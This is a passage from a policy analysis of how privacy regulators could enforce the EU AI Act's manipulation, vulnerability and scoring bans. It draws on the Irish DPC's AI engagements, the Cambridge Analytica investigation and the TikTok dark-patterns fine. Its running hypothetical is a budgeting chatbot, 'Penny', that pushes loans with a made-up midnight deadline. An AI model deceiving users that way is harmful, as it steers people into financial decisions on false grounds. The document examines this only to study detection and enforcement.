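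The Data Protection Commission (DPC) still supervises AI under the GDPR. Ireland has divided responsibility for the AI Act among 15 authorities, according to an editorial in The Irish Times (2026). The DPC has some functions under the Act, but it needs further legislation before it can supervise and enforce the Act, according to the DPC's *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*.

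### A quarter of the work

Over the five years, the DPC dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services. The Data Protection Commission (2026) names Airbnb, Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest, TikTok and X among the companies. The technologies included large language models, recommender systems, personalisation, age checks, facial recognition and AI agents.

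The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) engagements about AI rose significantly, partly because of generative AI. In May 2026 Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner responsible for supervision, said AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with the organisations it regulates, and 79% of that concerned generative AI, as Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, including 498 in the multinational technology sector. If Ryan's 25% also applies to 2025, roughly 300 of the 1,222 concerned AI.

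Recommender systems and personalisation determine what each person sees and when, so they matter a great deal for the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. The DPC has therefore been looking at the right kinds of product, but it is less clear whether it has asked the right questions about them.

### What an engagement consists of

In a supervision engagement, a company explains a product before launch, the DPC looks for problems, and the company fixes them before it processes anyone's data. This is not a formal investigation. The DPC describes the model as voluntary and compares it to a regulatory sandbox. Of 352 engagements with technology companies in 2025, the DPC began 200 and the companies began 152.

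ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table on a user's behalf, went through this process in 2025. OpenAI told the DPC about the product in February. The DPC read OpenAI's data protection impact assessment, a document describing risky data processing and how the company will limit the risks. It then asked for a technical demonstration of the back end so its staff could see the safeguards for themselves. It concluded that OpenAI was telling users too little about an unfamiliar technology. OpenAI rewrote its help pages, added a notice that users should monitor the agent, and launched the product in the EU in July.

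Other engagements that the DPC describes in its annual report followed a similar course:

| Product | What the DPC raised | What the company changed | First contact to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn: training generative AI on members' data | transparency, amount of data, sensitive data, under-18s | clearer notices, less data, filters for sensitive content, better exclusion of under-18s | March to November 2025 (planned) |
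| Meta: facial recognition to detect scam adverts that misuse celebrities' faces | transparency | clearer notices on which photos it processes and how long it keeps the data | September 2024 to March 2025 |
| Etsy: customer support chatbot | transparency, how long Etsy keeps the data | a link on the chatbot's first screen, retention periods in the privacy policy | March to September 2025 |

All these cases took five to eight months, which is quick for a regulator. But the DPC chose which cases to publish, and they are probably among its more successful ones.

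### When a product falls short

The DPC ended most of its AI engagements with recommendations. The companies in the published cases largely followed them, presumably because the DPC has harsher options. In June 2024 it asked Meta to pause its plan to train a language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta agreed. Meta later gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form, and added filters to the training data and the model's output.

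The DPC also checks what happens after launch. It required LinkedIn to report, within five months of starting, on how well its safeguards worked, and required a similar report from Meta after the first training run on European data. It has stated explicitly that it has neither approved the two companies' AI training nor found it compliant. That leaves it free to act later, although a company would surely tell a court that the regulator had seen the plan and let it proceed.

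If persuasion fails, the DPC can go to court or open a formal inquiry. In August 2024, as part of its work on AI, it made its first High Court application under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, according to the law firm William Fry's *Firm but fair*. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI.

An inquiry can end in a fine, but the company doesn't have to pay until the Irish courts confirm it. The DPC has imposed about EUR 4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely EUR 20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

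The DPC understandably prefers recommendations, but its engagements produce no ruling on whether a practice was lawful and usually little public evidence. Another authority trying to prove manipulation could use the Irish cases to decide which documents to request, but could not cite those cases as precedents.

### Mostly transparency

Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). These "decisions" seem to be recommendations rather than formal rulings. Some companies had a reason for telling people little. For example, a fraudster who knows how a fraud detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC has insisted that a company must inform people before it processes their data, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. It also does not accept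 notices that are hard to find or that accompany features people don't use.

The DPC's other main concern was the legal basis for training AI. Companies often rely on "legitimate interests", a GDPR rule that lets them process personal data without consent if their reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The DPC gives this subject about seven pages in its chapter on AI technologies, more than any other. The remaining headings are transparency, the right to object, data minimisation, children (about two pages), and automated decision-making (about one page). None of the headings concerns influence on people's behaviour.

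The emphasis on transparency is somewhat relevant to the manipulation ban, where openness also counts in a company's favour. But privacy law mainly requires companies to be open about what they do with data. Penny, the budgeting chatbot, could have a flawless privacy notice and still sell loans with a made-up deadline.

### Influence, vulnerability and scoring in the Irish cases

The clearest case of deception involves scam adverts on Meta's platforms, which use celebrities' faces to defraud people. The DPC examined the facial recognition tool that Meta wanted to use against these adverts. It asked what the celebrities knew about the processing of their photos, but did not have to establish how the adverts deceived anyone or what the victims lost. An enforcer of the manipulation ban would have to establish both if the adverts relied on AI.

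ChatGPT Agent raises the issue of influence less obviously. An agent that finds products for people can steer them towards one seller, and they may never see the alternatives. The DPC's published account of the case covers the notices to users and the security measures, but not how the agent chooses what to recommend.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, has the same emphasis. Several large companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through AI agents and similar tools. The DPC told them that this would break the GDPR and secured commitments that it would not happen. It also raised concerns about health data and other sensitive information. The statement was expressly about training, but the DPC is still assessing other issues with agents and may examine how they influence their users.

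The DPC says vulnerable people are a priority, but its work on them has mostly concerned how their personal data is handled. Its 2025 toolkit on adult safeguarding helps hospitals, charities and others handle the data of adults at risk. In the LinkedIn case, it was concerned that under-18s' data might end up in a training set. The AI Act's vulnerability ban would require it to ask whether a product takes advantage of a child's inexperience or an adult's disability. The DPC came closer to that question in its formal inquiry into TikTok, which it fined for steering children towards public settings.

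Scoring comes under the GDPR's rules on profiling and automated decision-making. The DPC has more to build on here than its single page on the subject suggests, because Irish government departments must consult it on any legislation that involves processing personal data. In 2025 it commented on 77 proposals. If a plan to rank benefit claimants by trustworthiness needed a new law, the department would have to consult the DPC, which would ask whether the ranking was necessary for a clear public purpose and whether its effect on people was disproportionate. These questions are close to the scoring ban's test for unfavourable treatment.

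The DPC also investigates ministries. In 2025 it issued a final decision on the Department of Social Protection's use of facial matching for the Public Services Card.

Manipulation hardly comes up in these cases. That is only weak evidence that the DPC could not handle it, since the GDPR does not require a regulator to prove that a product changed anyone's decision. It is better evidence of what the DPC's staff are used to asking. They could have raised influence under the GDPR's fairness principle, but none of the AI product cases described above seems to have depended on it.

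### Penny in an Irish engagement

Suppose Penny's maker had brought the chatbot to the DPC before launch. The DPC's staff are good at reading technical documents and following data through a company, and they would probably soon discover that account balances were reaching a system that sells loans. They would ask what legal basis the company had, what it told users and whether users could object. The company might then stop using overdraft data, which would also end the late-night sales messages aimed at overdrawn users. That would protect users without anyone having to prove manipulation.

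The regulator would probably miss the false deadline. It uses no personal data, and it would not appear in the impact assessment because Penny learned it in training. A live demonstration might reveal it, but only if someone continued the conversation until Penny made a loan offer and then checked whether the offer expired at midnight.

Even then, the DPC could not measure Penny's effect on real customers, because Penny would not have any yet. It could get that evidence later by requiring a follow-up report, as it did with LinkedIn. The report would have to state what share of users accepted each version of the offer, how the company assigned users to the versions, and how many borrowers later fell behind on their payments.

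The DPC already regularly demands such reports. It would need someone who knows enough about experiments to write the questions and spot misleading answers. For example, a company might compare users who saw the deadline with users who had switched off sales messages, but these groups would differ even without the deadline. One or two behavioural scientists could probably do this work for many cases, and could also design tests in which investigators pose as customers.

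Assessing harm takes different knowledge. An economist or debt adviser could help the regulator judge whether a loan at 39% is ruinous for a household. It is partly a clinical question whether a companion chatbot has made someone dependent on it, and a regulator used to assessing risks to people's rights has little basis for answering it. It could hire a psychologist for the individual case. The regulator would need less outside help in scoring cases, where most of the work is tracing the data and judging whether the treatment is proportionate.

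### What the AI Act requires staff to know

Article 70(3), in the AI Act's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, people, technology and infrastructure. Each authority must have enough staff permanently available who know the following subjects in depth:

- how AI works
- data and the computing behind it
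- data protection
- cybersecurity
- fundamental rights
- risks to health and safety
- the standards and laws that apply.

A privacy regulator should already understand data protection and fundamental rights, and much of what it needs to know about data and cybersecurity. It is likely to be weakest on health and safety, which product inspectors know better.

The list does not include behavioural science, psychology or consumer behaviour, so a government could meet every listed requirement and still have nobody who can tell whether a chatbot distorted its users' decisions. "Health and safety risks" arguably includes psychological harm, in which case an authority needs permanent staff who understand it. Those staff could help assess the harm condition, but not material distortion, which concerns how people make choices. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the general duty to provide adequate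 resources could cover behavioural scientists wherever an authority enforces the manipulation ban.

Member states must review these requirements every year. They also had to report to the European Commission by 2 August 2025 on their authorities' money and staff, and whether these were adequate. They must report again every two years, next in August 2027.

### Staff, budgets and a flood of complaints

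The DPC grew from 196 staff at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026, an increase of about half. Its 2025 budget was EUR 29.12 million, only about EUR 1 million more than the year before, and two thirds of it went on pay.

The posts the DPC advertised in 2025 included regulatory technologists at two levels, a legal analyst and a senior regulatory lawyer. The DPC mentions no recruitment competitions for psychologists or behavioural scientists in its annual report, though it does not claim to list every competition. Its senior managers include a head of regulatory technology and a head of international affairs who is also responsible for the AI Act.

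Most of the DPC's 295 staff do work other than supervising AI. In 2025 the DPC received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734. It also received 6,521 notifications of data breaches, half of them about correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. Many complainants now use AI to write their complaints, which has made the paperwork longer and more complex. An authority that must answer thousands of individual complaints will find it hard to keep staff free for a long manipulation case, so the permanently available staff mentioned in Article 70(3) are likely to matter.

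The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has the same problem on a smaller scale. It received 2,725 complaints in 2025, nearly five times as many as in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, which links the rise to AI tools. Only 133 were admissible, but the EDPS still had to read the rest.

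The EDPS created a dedicated AI unit in October 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Use of personal data by artificial intelligences dominated work of EDPS*. The EDPS (2026) called 2025 a foundational year for its coming role as a market surveillance authority.

### The AI Office's new team

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A few days later, the Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Each figure is about an eighth of the DPC's headcount, but the AI Office staff do not have to handle cases such as misdirected letters.

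The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to the most advanced models. It can fine companies that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission has reserved the right to interview companies' employees and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Employees could be valuable witnesses in a manipulation case, since some of them usually know what the company tested and why it kept the version that sold best.

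The Commission counts harmful manipulation among the "systemic risks" that the makers of powerful models must address. This duty is separate from the ban in Article 5, and the Office can enforce it without showing that any particular user was harmed. But testing whether a model can manipulate people takes many of the same skills as proving that a product has done so. If the Office hires people with those skills, they will work on the largest models and on chatbots such as ChatGPT, not on small companies' products like Penny.

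## Cambridge Analytica: a privacy regulator investigates psychological targeting

Influence on people's decisions hardly came up in the Irish cases. In the UK, an allegation of hidden influence led to what was then the largest investigation by any privacy regulator. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was suspected of using Facebook data to infer voters' personalities and then showing them advertisements written to match. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, formally opened the investigation in May 2017 and closed it in October 2020. It found serious breaches of data protection law but did not establish that the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

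The UK was an EU member for most of that time, and the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied to the conduct, implemented the EU directive that preceded the GDPR.

### From a quiz to an advertisement

The method came from academic research. Psychologists at Cambridge University had compared people's scores on a personality test with the pages they "liked" on Facebook. They claimed that 68 likes were enough to predict many traits with high accuracy, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). Cambridge Analytica wanted to do the same with American voters but had no access to the data. One of the psychologists, David Stillwell, refused to share his, citing data protection. Aleksandr Kogan, another academic with links to the university, offered to collect new data in 2014. The alleged technique then had five steps:

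1. Kogan's company ran a Facebook quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife. A survey firm paid people less than a dollar each to take its personality test, and about 320,000 did.
2. The app also collected the profiles and likes of those people's Facebook friends, unless their privacy settings prevented it. Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people, or about 270 for each person who took the quiz.
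3. The test results showed which likes went with which traits. A model could then predict the personalities of the friends, who had taken no test.
4. Cambridge Analytica matched the predictions for about 30 million American voters with electoral and commercial records, using names, birth dates and locations. It added scores for things like party preference and grouped similar people together.
5. A campaign could show each group advertisements designed for people of that type.

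The app's users gave a kind of permission when a dialog box asked them for access to their own data and some of their friends' data, but the friends saw no such box. The Australian privacy regulator, the OAIC, recorded the dialog box's request in a later agreement with Facebook's parent company, Meta.

### Forty investigators and 700 terabytes

The case began in early 2017, when The Observer newspaper alleged that Cambridge Analytica had helped Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning for Brexit, to target voters. Whistleblowers and former employees later provided more information. At times, more than 40 ICO staff worked on the investigation full time. They spoke to nearly 100 people and concentrated on 30 organisations, including political parties, data brokers and Facebook. The ICO also hired outside experts for legal work and to recover data from damaged machines, but it mentions no psychologists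 or specialists in persuasion among them.

On the evening of 23 March 2018, investigators entered Cambridge Analytica's premises with a warrant and searched until three in the morning. Elsewhere they found servers that someone had disconnected and physically damaged. They eventually reviewed material including 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, according to the ICO's (2020) closing letter to a parliamentary committee.

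The ICO had strong powers over premises and documents but weaker ones over people. Under the 1998 Act, it could serve information notices, which are formal demands for information, only on organisations responsible for data. Parliament extended this power to other persons in 2018, after the case led the ICO to ask for more powers. The ICO invited Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, to interviews under caution, and both refused. Several senior figures, who were the people best placed to explain whether the targeting had worked, were still refusing in 2020.

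An appeal also delayed the investigation. The political party UKIP challenged an information notice in November 2017, and a year later that part of the investigation was still at a standstill. Some evidence had been deleted before the ICO arrived. After press reports in 2015, Facebook had told Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, and employees deleted databases and backups in 2016 and 2017.

### What the ICO could prove, and the fines

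To show that the data use was unlawful, the ICO had to compare what people were told with what Cambridge Analytica did. Neither the quiz takers nor their friends knew that the company would receive their data, infer their political opinions and use the results in campaigns. They had not validly consented, and the company had no other legal basis. Contracts, emails and the databases were good evidence of this. The law applied even though the voters were American, because a British company had processed their data in Britain.

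The ICO did consider harm, but of a kind that was easy to show, and it did not need to find that an advertisement had left anyone worse off. It concluded that the political profiling had probably caused substantial distress, and cited the number of people affected and the public reaction as sufficient evidence.

Cambridge Analytica went into administration in May 2018, six weeks after the search. The ICO would otherwise have imposed a substantial fine, but decided a fine would only take money from the company's creditors. It did prosecute SCL Elections, the company behind the Cambridge Analytica name, for ignoring an order to give an American professor, David Carroll, the data it held about him, which led to a fine of GBP 18,000. The ICO also passed information to the Insolvency Service, which disqualified Nix from running companies for seven years.

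Facebook received the largest fine, GBP 500,000, in October 2018. The ICO found that it had let apps collect people's data without sufficiently clear and informed consent, and had failed to check what the apps did. In May 2014, for example, Facebook rejected Kogan's request for extended access to its data but left his app connected for the rest of a one-year grace period. The fine was the highest the 1998 Act allowed. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote in the penalty notice that a higher fine would otherwise have been "reasonable and proportionate", as the law firm Bird & Bird reports. The GDPR, which has a much higher maximum fine, came into force too late to apply to this conduct.

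Facebook appealed, arguing that Denham's comments in the press showed bias, according to Bird & Bird's *UK & EU Data Protection Bulletin* (2019). In June 2019 the tribunal ordered the ICO to disclose how it had reached its decision. The ICO appealed that order, and the two sides settled in October. Facebook paid the full sum but admitted no liability, as the ICO (2019) announced. The settlement ended the case two and a half years after the investigation began, without a court ruling on whether Facebook had broken the law.

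### What the closing letter concluded

Denham's staff spent much of the remaining time reconstructing how Cambridge Analytica had handled data, to learn whether others could do the same and what risk that would pose.

The ICO found that the methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The company had downloaded free software libraries, tried the standard algorithms in them and kept whichever predicted best. Investigators saw no sign of proprietary technology. The company's claim to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans seemed exaggerated.

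The ICO concluded that the models had some success in predicting the attributes of people whose data they were trained on, but that their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". The letter gives no figure. Internal messages showed that some employees also doubted the predictions and worried about what their managers were telling the public.

The alleged technique involved both predicting voters' traits and persuading them with advertisements, and this finding concerned only the prediction. The ICO did not test the advertisements, which might have failed to move voters whom a model had correctly identified as anxious, or worked well even with a crude model. It suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine whether Kogan's data had gone into any specific part of a campaign.

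The letter also stated that Cambridge Analytica had not taken part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that newspapers and politicians treated this as a general acquittal. The letter did not clear the company, since the ICO had confirmed its earlier findings about the unlawful use of data. But it also does not support the claim that secret psychological targeting won elections. Denham had already told Parliament in 2018 that "we may never know" whether the targeting influenced voters.

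### Does targeting by personality work?

Experiments suggest that psychological targeting works a little, at least on how people rate an advertisement. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked about 800 British people to rate political advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness to experience. The further an advertisement was from the reader's personality, the less persuasive the reader found it. Ratings fell by 0.03 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch, and by 0.07 to 0.08 points for real Facebook advertisements. Simchon and colleagues calculated that tailoring could persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000, but they counted people as persuaded if their rating passed the midpoint of the scale, which is much easier to achieve than a changed vote.

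Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found a larger gap of 0.15 to 0.22 points between matching and non-matching advertisements. They had selected people who scored especially high or low on the personality trait of openness, for whom a match should matter most. A pop-up warning that the advertisement seemed tailored to the reader made almost no difference. The European Commission's guidelines treat transparency as a main difference between persuasion and manipulation, yet a company could disclose its targeting and lose very little of the effect.

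Conversation with a chatbot moves people more than a fixed text does, but little of the difference comes from tailoring the message to the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. A model simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Giving models information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

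AI makes it cheap to tailor messages. Cambridge Analytica would have needed copywriters for every group of voters, whereas a company can now generate the versions automatically. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled direct comparisons and found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between messages written by AI and by people (an effect size of 0.02, where 0.2 counts as small). In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), participants were about equally likely to prefer personality-matched advertisements written by AI and by human experts.

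The effects may be greater in shopping than in politics. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a study in which participants saw an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts and then said how much they would pay for the phone. Participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered USD 33 more. They did not actually buy the phone, but a stated price is closer to a financial decision than a rating is.

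None of these studies shows what effect Cambridge Analytica's advertisements had. Effects also tend to be smaller in real life than in surveys. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks, and attitudes moved a tenth as far as they did after one openly persuasive conversation.

### The same file under the manipulation ban

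The evidence of secret profiling in the ICO's 700 terabytes of data would help an enforcer of the EU's manipulation ban show a manipulative technique, but the enforcer would also need the advertisements, the instructions given to their writers, and Facebook's records of who saw which version. The case would be much stronger if anxious voters had seen a frightening version that others had not. If every group had seen the same advertisement, the company would only have chosen its audience.

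Proving that the targeting altered a decision would be harder. The Commission accepts proof that a technique is capable of distorting behaviour, so the enforcer could rely partly on published experiments. The company would argue that a fraction of a point is not an appreciable effect. It would also insist on separating the effect of tailoring from that of ordinary political advertising, which is lawful. A gain this small from tailoring would probably not satisfy the stricter Danish guidance.

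The best evidence would be a randomised test in which some voters saw the tailored version, some saw a general one and some saw neither. The test would have to be very large, because the effect could be small. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate, statistically indistinguishable from zero, that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. Reliably detecting an effect of that size in an evenly divided electorate would take about 80,000 people in each group. Facebook could have run such a test, but a regulator could hardly do so after the election. Even Facebook would have had to ask people how they voted, because the ballot is secret.

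Even if the enforcer had such a test, the case might fail on the harm condition. A vote for a different candidate is not obviously physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. An advertisement would meet the condition if it frightened someone into serious illness, and might if it led them to give up their savings. The distress that the ICO found would not meet it, because that distress came from learning about the profiling rather than from a distorted decision.

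Proof of causation would fail even earlier. The ICO could trace Kogan's data to Cambridge Analytica's database and scores, but not to an identifiable advertisement. Without that connection, an enforcer could not link the profiling to any voter's decision, however persuasive the advertisements were.

A privacy regulator would also have to handle evidence differently in a manipulation case. The ICO made Cambridge Analytica's business partners certify that they had deleted the data, and had data and models destroyed where necessary before returning seized equipment. That is the right remedy for people whose data a company has taken unlawfully. But in a manipulation case, an expert for either side might need the models to test whether the technique worked, so the regulator would have to keep a secure copy until the last appeal was over.

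## TikTok: a fine for steering children towards public settings

In September 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined TikTok EUR 345 million for its handling of children's data. It found, among other things, that two pop-up messages had unfairly pushed teenagers towards public settings. Regulators could see the alleged steering in the pop-ups themselves, whereas the ICO never managed to connect Cambridge Analytica's profiles to a particular advertisement. The finding about the pop-ups came from Berlin's regulator rather than the DPC, and it seems to have added nothing to the fine.

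The DPC opened the inquiry on its own initiative in September 2021, partly at the request of the Dutch privacy regulator, which had already investigated TikTok, according to NL Times' *TikTok fined €345 million in data privacy case* (2023). The inquiry covered 31 July to 31 December 2020 and focused on users aged 13 to 17. Their accounts, like everyone else's, were public by default. Unregistered visitors could view some of their content on TikTok's website, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023).

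### Two pop-ups

The first pop-up appeared when a child created an account, and the second when a child with a public account was about to post their first public video.

| | Registration | First public video |
|---|---|---|
| Message, in substance | Only approved followers can see a private account's content. Otherwise everyone can see your videos. | Your account is public and anyone can see your public videos. You can change this in your privacy settings. |
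| More private option | "Go Private" | "Cancel", in light grey |
| Option on the right | "Skip" | "Post Now", in bold, dark type |
| Effect of the option on the right | public account | public video |

Pressing "Skip" left a child's account visible and also made other settings public, so that strangers could, for example, comment on the child's videos.

TikTok described the first pop-up as a nudge towards privacy. It filled the whole screen, explained what a private account was and had a prominent "Go Private" button. This defence has some merit, since going private took one tap, the same as skipping. The second pop-up is harder to defend. Posting publicly took one tap, but a child who wanted privacy had to cancel, look for the privacy settings without a link, and find the right one.

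### An objection from Berlin

In its draft decision of September 2022, the DPC wrote that the word "Skip" seemed to trivialise the choice of a private account, and that the wording and colours of the second pop-up clearly encouraged public posting. It proposed to find that TikTok had chosen unsafe defaults, made more data public than necessary and explained the consequences badly. It also criticised Family Pairing, a feature that links a child's account to an adult's. But it did not propose to find that the pop-ups were unfair.

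Under the GDPR, a lead regulator must show its draft decision to the other regulators concerned. Berlin's regulator, also acting for the state of Baden-Württemberg, objected that the DPC had described dark patterns without drawing any legal consequence from them. It warned that other platforms might read the decision as at least partial permission to use them.

The DPC rejected the objection. It said that no other country's regulator had raised the issue, and that it had not investigated unfair design, so TikTok had never had a chance to answer the accusation. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which adopted its *Binding Decision 2/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* on 2 August 2023. The Board replied that a single reasoned objection is enough, and that TikTok had commented on this one in April, at length and with expert opinions. It ordered the DPC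 to add a finding that TikTok had breached the fairness principle.

The case took two years. The DPC spent one year investigating and writing a draft, and the regulators spent almost another settling their disagreements. The conduct was already nine months old when the inquiry opened.

### How the Board applied the fairness principle to a screen

The fairness principle forbids misleading uses of personal data, among others, but it does not mention interface design. The Board applied it to interface design using its own earlier guidance, which it quotes in the decision (published in Danish as the EDPB's *Bindende afgørelse 2/2023 om tvisten forelagt af den irske tilsynsmyndighed* (2023)). Under that guidance, people should have as much control over their data as possible, so a company must present privacy options neutrally, make them equally visible, and not make the protective one harder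 to choose. It must also take account of the imbalance of power between itself and its users, which is greater when the users are children.

The Board then went through the two screens and criticised these features:

- The word "Skip" made the decision look unimportant.
- Both public options were on the right, where users expect the button that takes them to the next step.
- "Post Now" stood out more than "Cancel".
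- The second pop-up mentioned the privacy settings but did not link to them.
- The words "everyone" and "anyone" did not make clear that people without a TikTok account could watch too.

It agreed with Berlin that the pop-ups pushed children towards a particular decision and led them to make it subconsciously. It also thought TikTok had apparently chosen the public default on purpose, to increase engagement and sharing, but the finding did not depend on this.

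TikTok complained that the Board was judging it by guidelines on dark patterns that did not exist in 2020. The Board answered that the duty to be fair comes from the GDPR itself, and that it had warned against manipulative wording and design in its guidance since 2019. This answer is reasonable on the general duty but less convincing on the details, because a designer in 2020 could hardly have worked out from a duty to be fair which side of the screen a button should go on.

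### Nobody measured what children did

The Board cited no figure for how many children pressed "Skip" and no experiment on the position of the buttons. It relied on Berlin's objection for the claim that most users press the button on the right, a habit the objection attributed to muscle memory. It cited a 2018 report by the Norwegian Consumer Council for the wider point that defaults nudge people into giving up data. TikTok's experts denied that the pop-ups contained any dark patterns, but the Board did not discuss their opinions in its reasoning on fairness.

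Under the GDPR this was enough, because the rule concerns how a company presents a choice, but it is weak evidence about children's behaviour. If most children had pressed "Go Private", the first pop-up would still have been badly designed but would have misled few of them. TikTok could have tested the effect of the button's position by showing half its new users the buttons in reverse order. Suppose 70% had skipped with "Skip" on the right and 55% with it on the left. The position would then explain the decision of about 15 children in every 100, and the default, the wording and the children's own wishes would explain the rest. A regulator could have asked whether TikTok had run such a test, but did not legally need to.

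Even if the AI Act's bans had been in force, they would not have covered these pop-ups, because a fixed message with two buttons is not an AI system. If an AI system had written the messages and arranged the buttons for each child, the Board's analysis would have been useful evidence of a manipulative technique. It might also have helped to prove material distortion under the European Commission's test, though an enforcer would want published experiments to support the point about muscle memory. It would have been unlikely to satisfy the stricter Danish test.

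The regulators came closer to meeting the harm condition than the ICO had. The DPC listed grooming, bullying, social anxiety and damage to self-esteem among the dangers of a public account, and judged the risks high in likelihood and severity. The Board agreed, while TikTok called the risks hypothetical. The regulators' judgement concerned risk and did not rely on a documented victim, but likely harm can be enough under the AI Act too. An enforcer would probably prefer the vulnerability ban here, since distortion is easier to prove when the users are children.

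### Why the Board could not decide on age checks

Italy's regulator had objected to a different part of the draft, in which the DPC concluded that TikTok's measures for keeping out children under 13 complied with the GDPR. The Italian regulator thought the measures clearly did not comply.

TikTok asked new users for their date of birth and refused those who gave an age under 13, without telling them why. Moderators removed children under 13 whom they discovered later. TikTok did not ask for identity documents, and the DPC accepted that asking for them would be disproportionate, since many children have none.

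The Board had serious doubts about these measures. A child who was refused an account could easily guess why, because TikTok had asked only for a date of birth and Apple's app store labelled the app "12+". TikTok had also not shown how long younger children's accounts stayed up before moderators removed them.

Even so, the Board did not find a breach. Article 25 of the GDPR requires measures that are appropriate given the risks, the costs and the state of the art (the technology available at the time). The Board knew of a 2018 British standard for age checks and an older German postal identification service. But it did not have enough information about which methods available in late 2020 could reliably confirm the age of children as young as 13. It could only make the DPC remove its finding that TikTok had complied and state instead that a breach could not be established.

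This is a little surprising, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance, and the Board doubted that TikTok had done so. The Board could have held the gap in the evidence against TikTok, but it treated the state of the art as something it needed to know for itself. It decides disputes on a file that the national regulator compiles, and by 2023 it was too late to commission a study of the age checks available in 2020.

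A manipulation case could fail in the same way if it depended on whether a provider had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. Which steps count as appropriate depends on what other companies could do at the time, and AI safeguards change much faster than age checks. An investigator would therefore have to collect evidence about other companies' safeguards at the start of the investigation.

### What the fine was for

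The DPC adopted its final decision on 1 September 2023. It reprimanded TikTok, ordered it to bring its processing into compliance within three months and imposed fines totalling EUR 345 million (Data Protection Commission, 2023). As part of the order, TikTok had to remove the dark patterns from both pop-ups.

The size of the fine says little about how seriously the regulators took manipulation. The DPC's draft, written before anyone had proposed a breach of fairness, already contained three ranges for the fines:

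| Breach | Proposed fine |
|---|---|
| Public defaults | EUR 55–100 million |
| Family Pairing | EUR 55–100 million |
| Poor information for children | EUR 110–180 million |

Together these come to between EUR 220 million and EUR 380 million, and the final total lies within that range. Berlin had asked for a higher fine because of the dark patterns, but the Board rejected the request because it lacked supporting reasons. The largest part of the fine was for telling children too little, which fits the DPC's emphasis on transparency in its supervision of AI.

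The order came too late to change much, because TikTok had made the accounts of users aged 13 to 15 private by default in early 2021, before the inquiry opened. MyJoyOnline reported that TikTok called most of the criticism "no longer relevant" for that reason. The company promised to start giving new users aged 16 and 17 private settings later in September 2023.

### TikTok's challenge

In October 2023 TikTok asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-1030/23* (2023), TikTok argues that the Board exceeded its powers, violated the company's right to good administration and made a legal error in calling the pop-ups unfair. It also argues that the dispute procedure is incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

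For more than two years it was unclear whether the court could hear the case. In December 2022 the General Court had dismissed a similar action by WhatsApp, ruling that the Board's decisions bind only the regulators and do not directly concern the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) overturned that ruling in February 2026, which should remove the same obstacle for TikTok. The General Court does not appear to have ruled on TikTok's arguments yet, so the finding of unfair design stands but remains open to challenge.

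The judgment lets a company challenge both the Board's decision in Luxembourg and the national decision in the national courts, as Wilson Sonsini's *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026) explains. A fairness finding that the Board imposes on a reluctant national regulator may therefore have to withstand challenges in two sets of proceedings.

### Counting clicks

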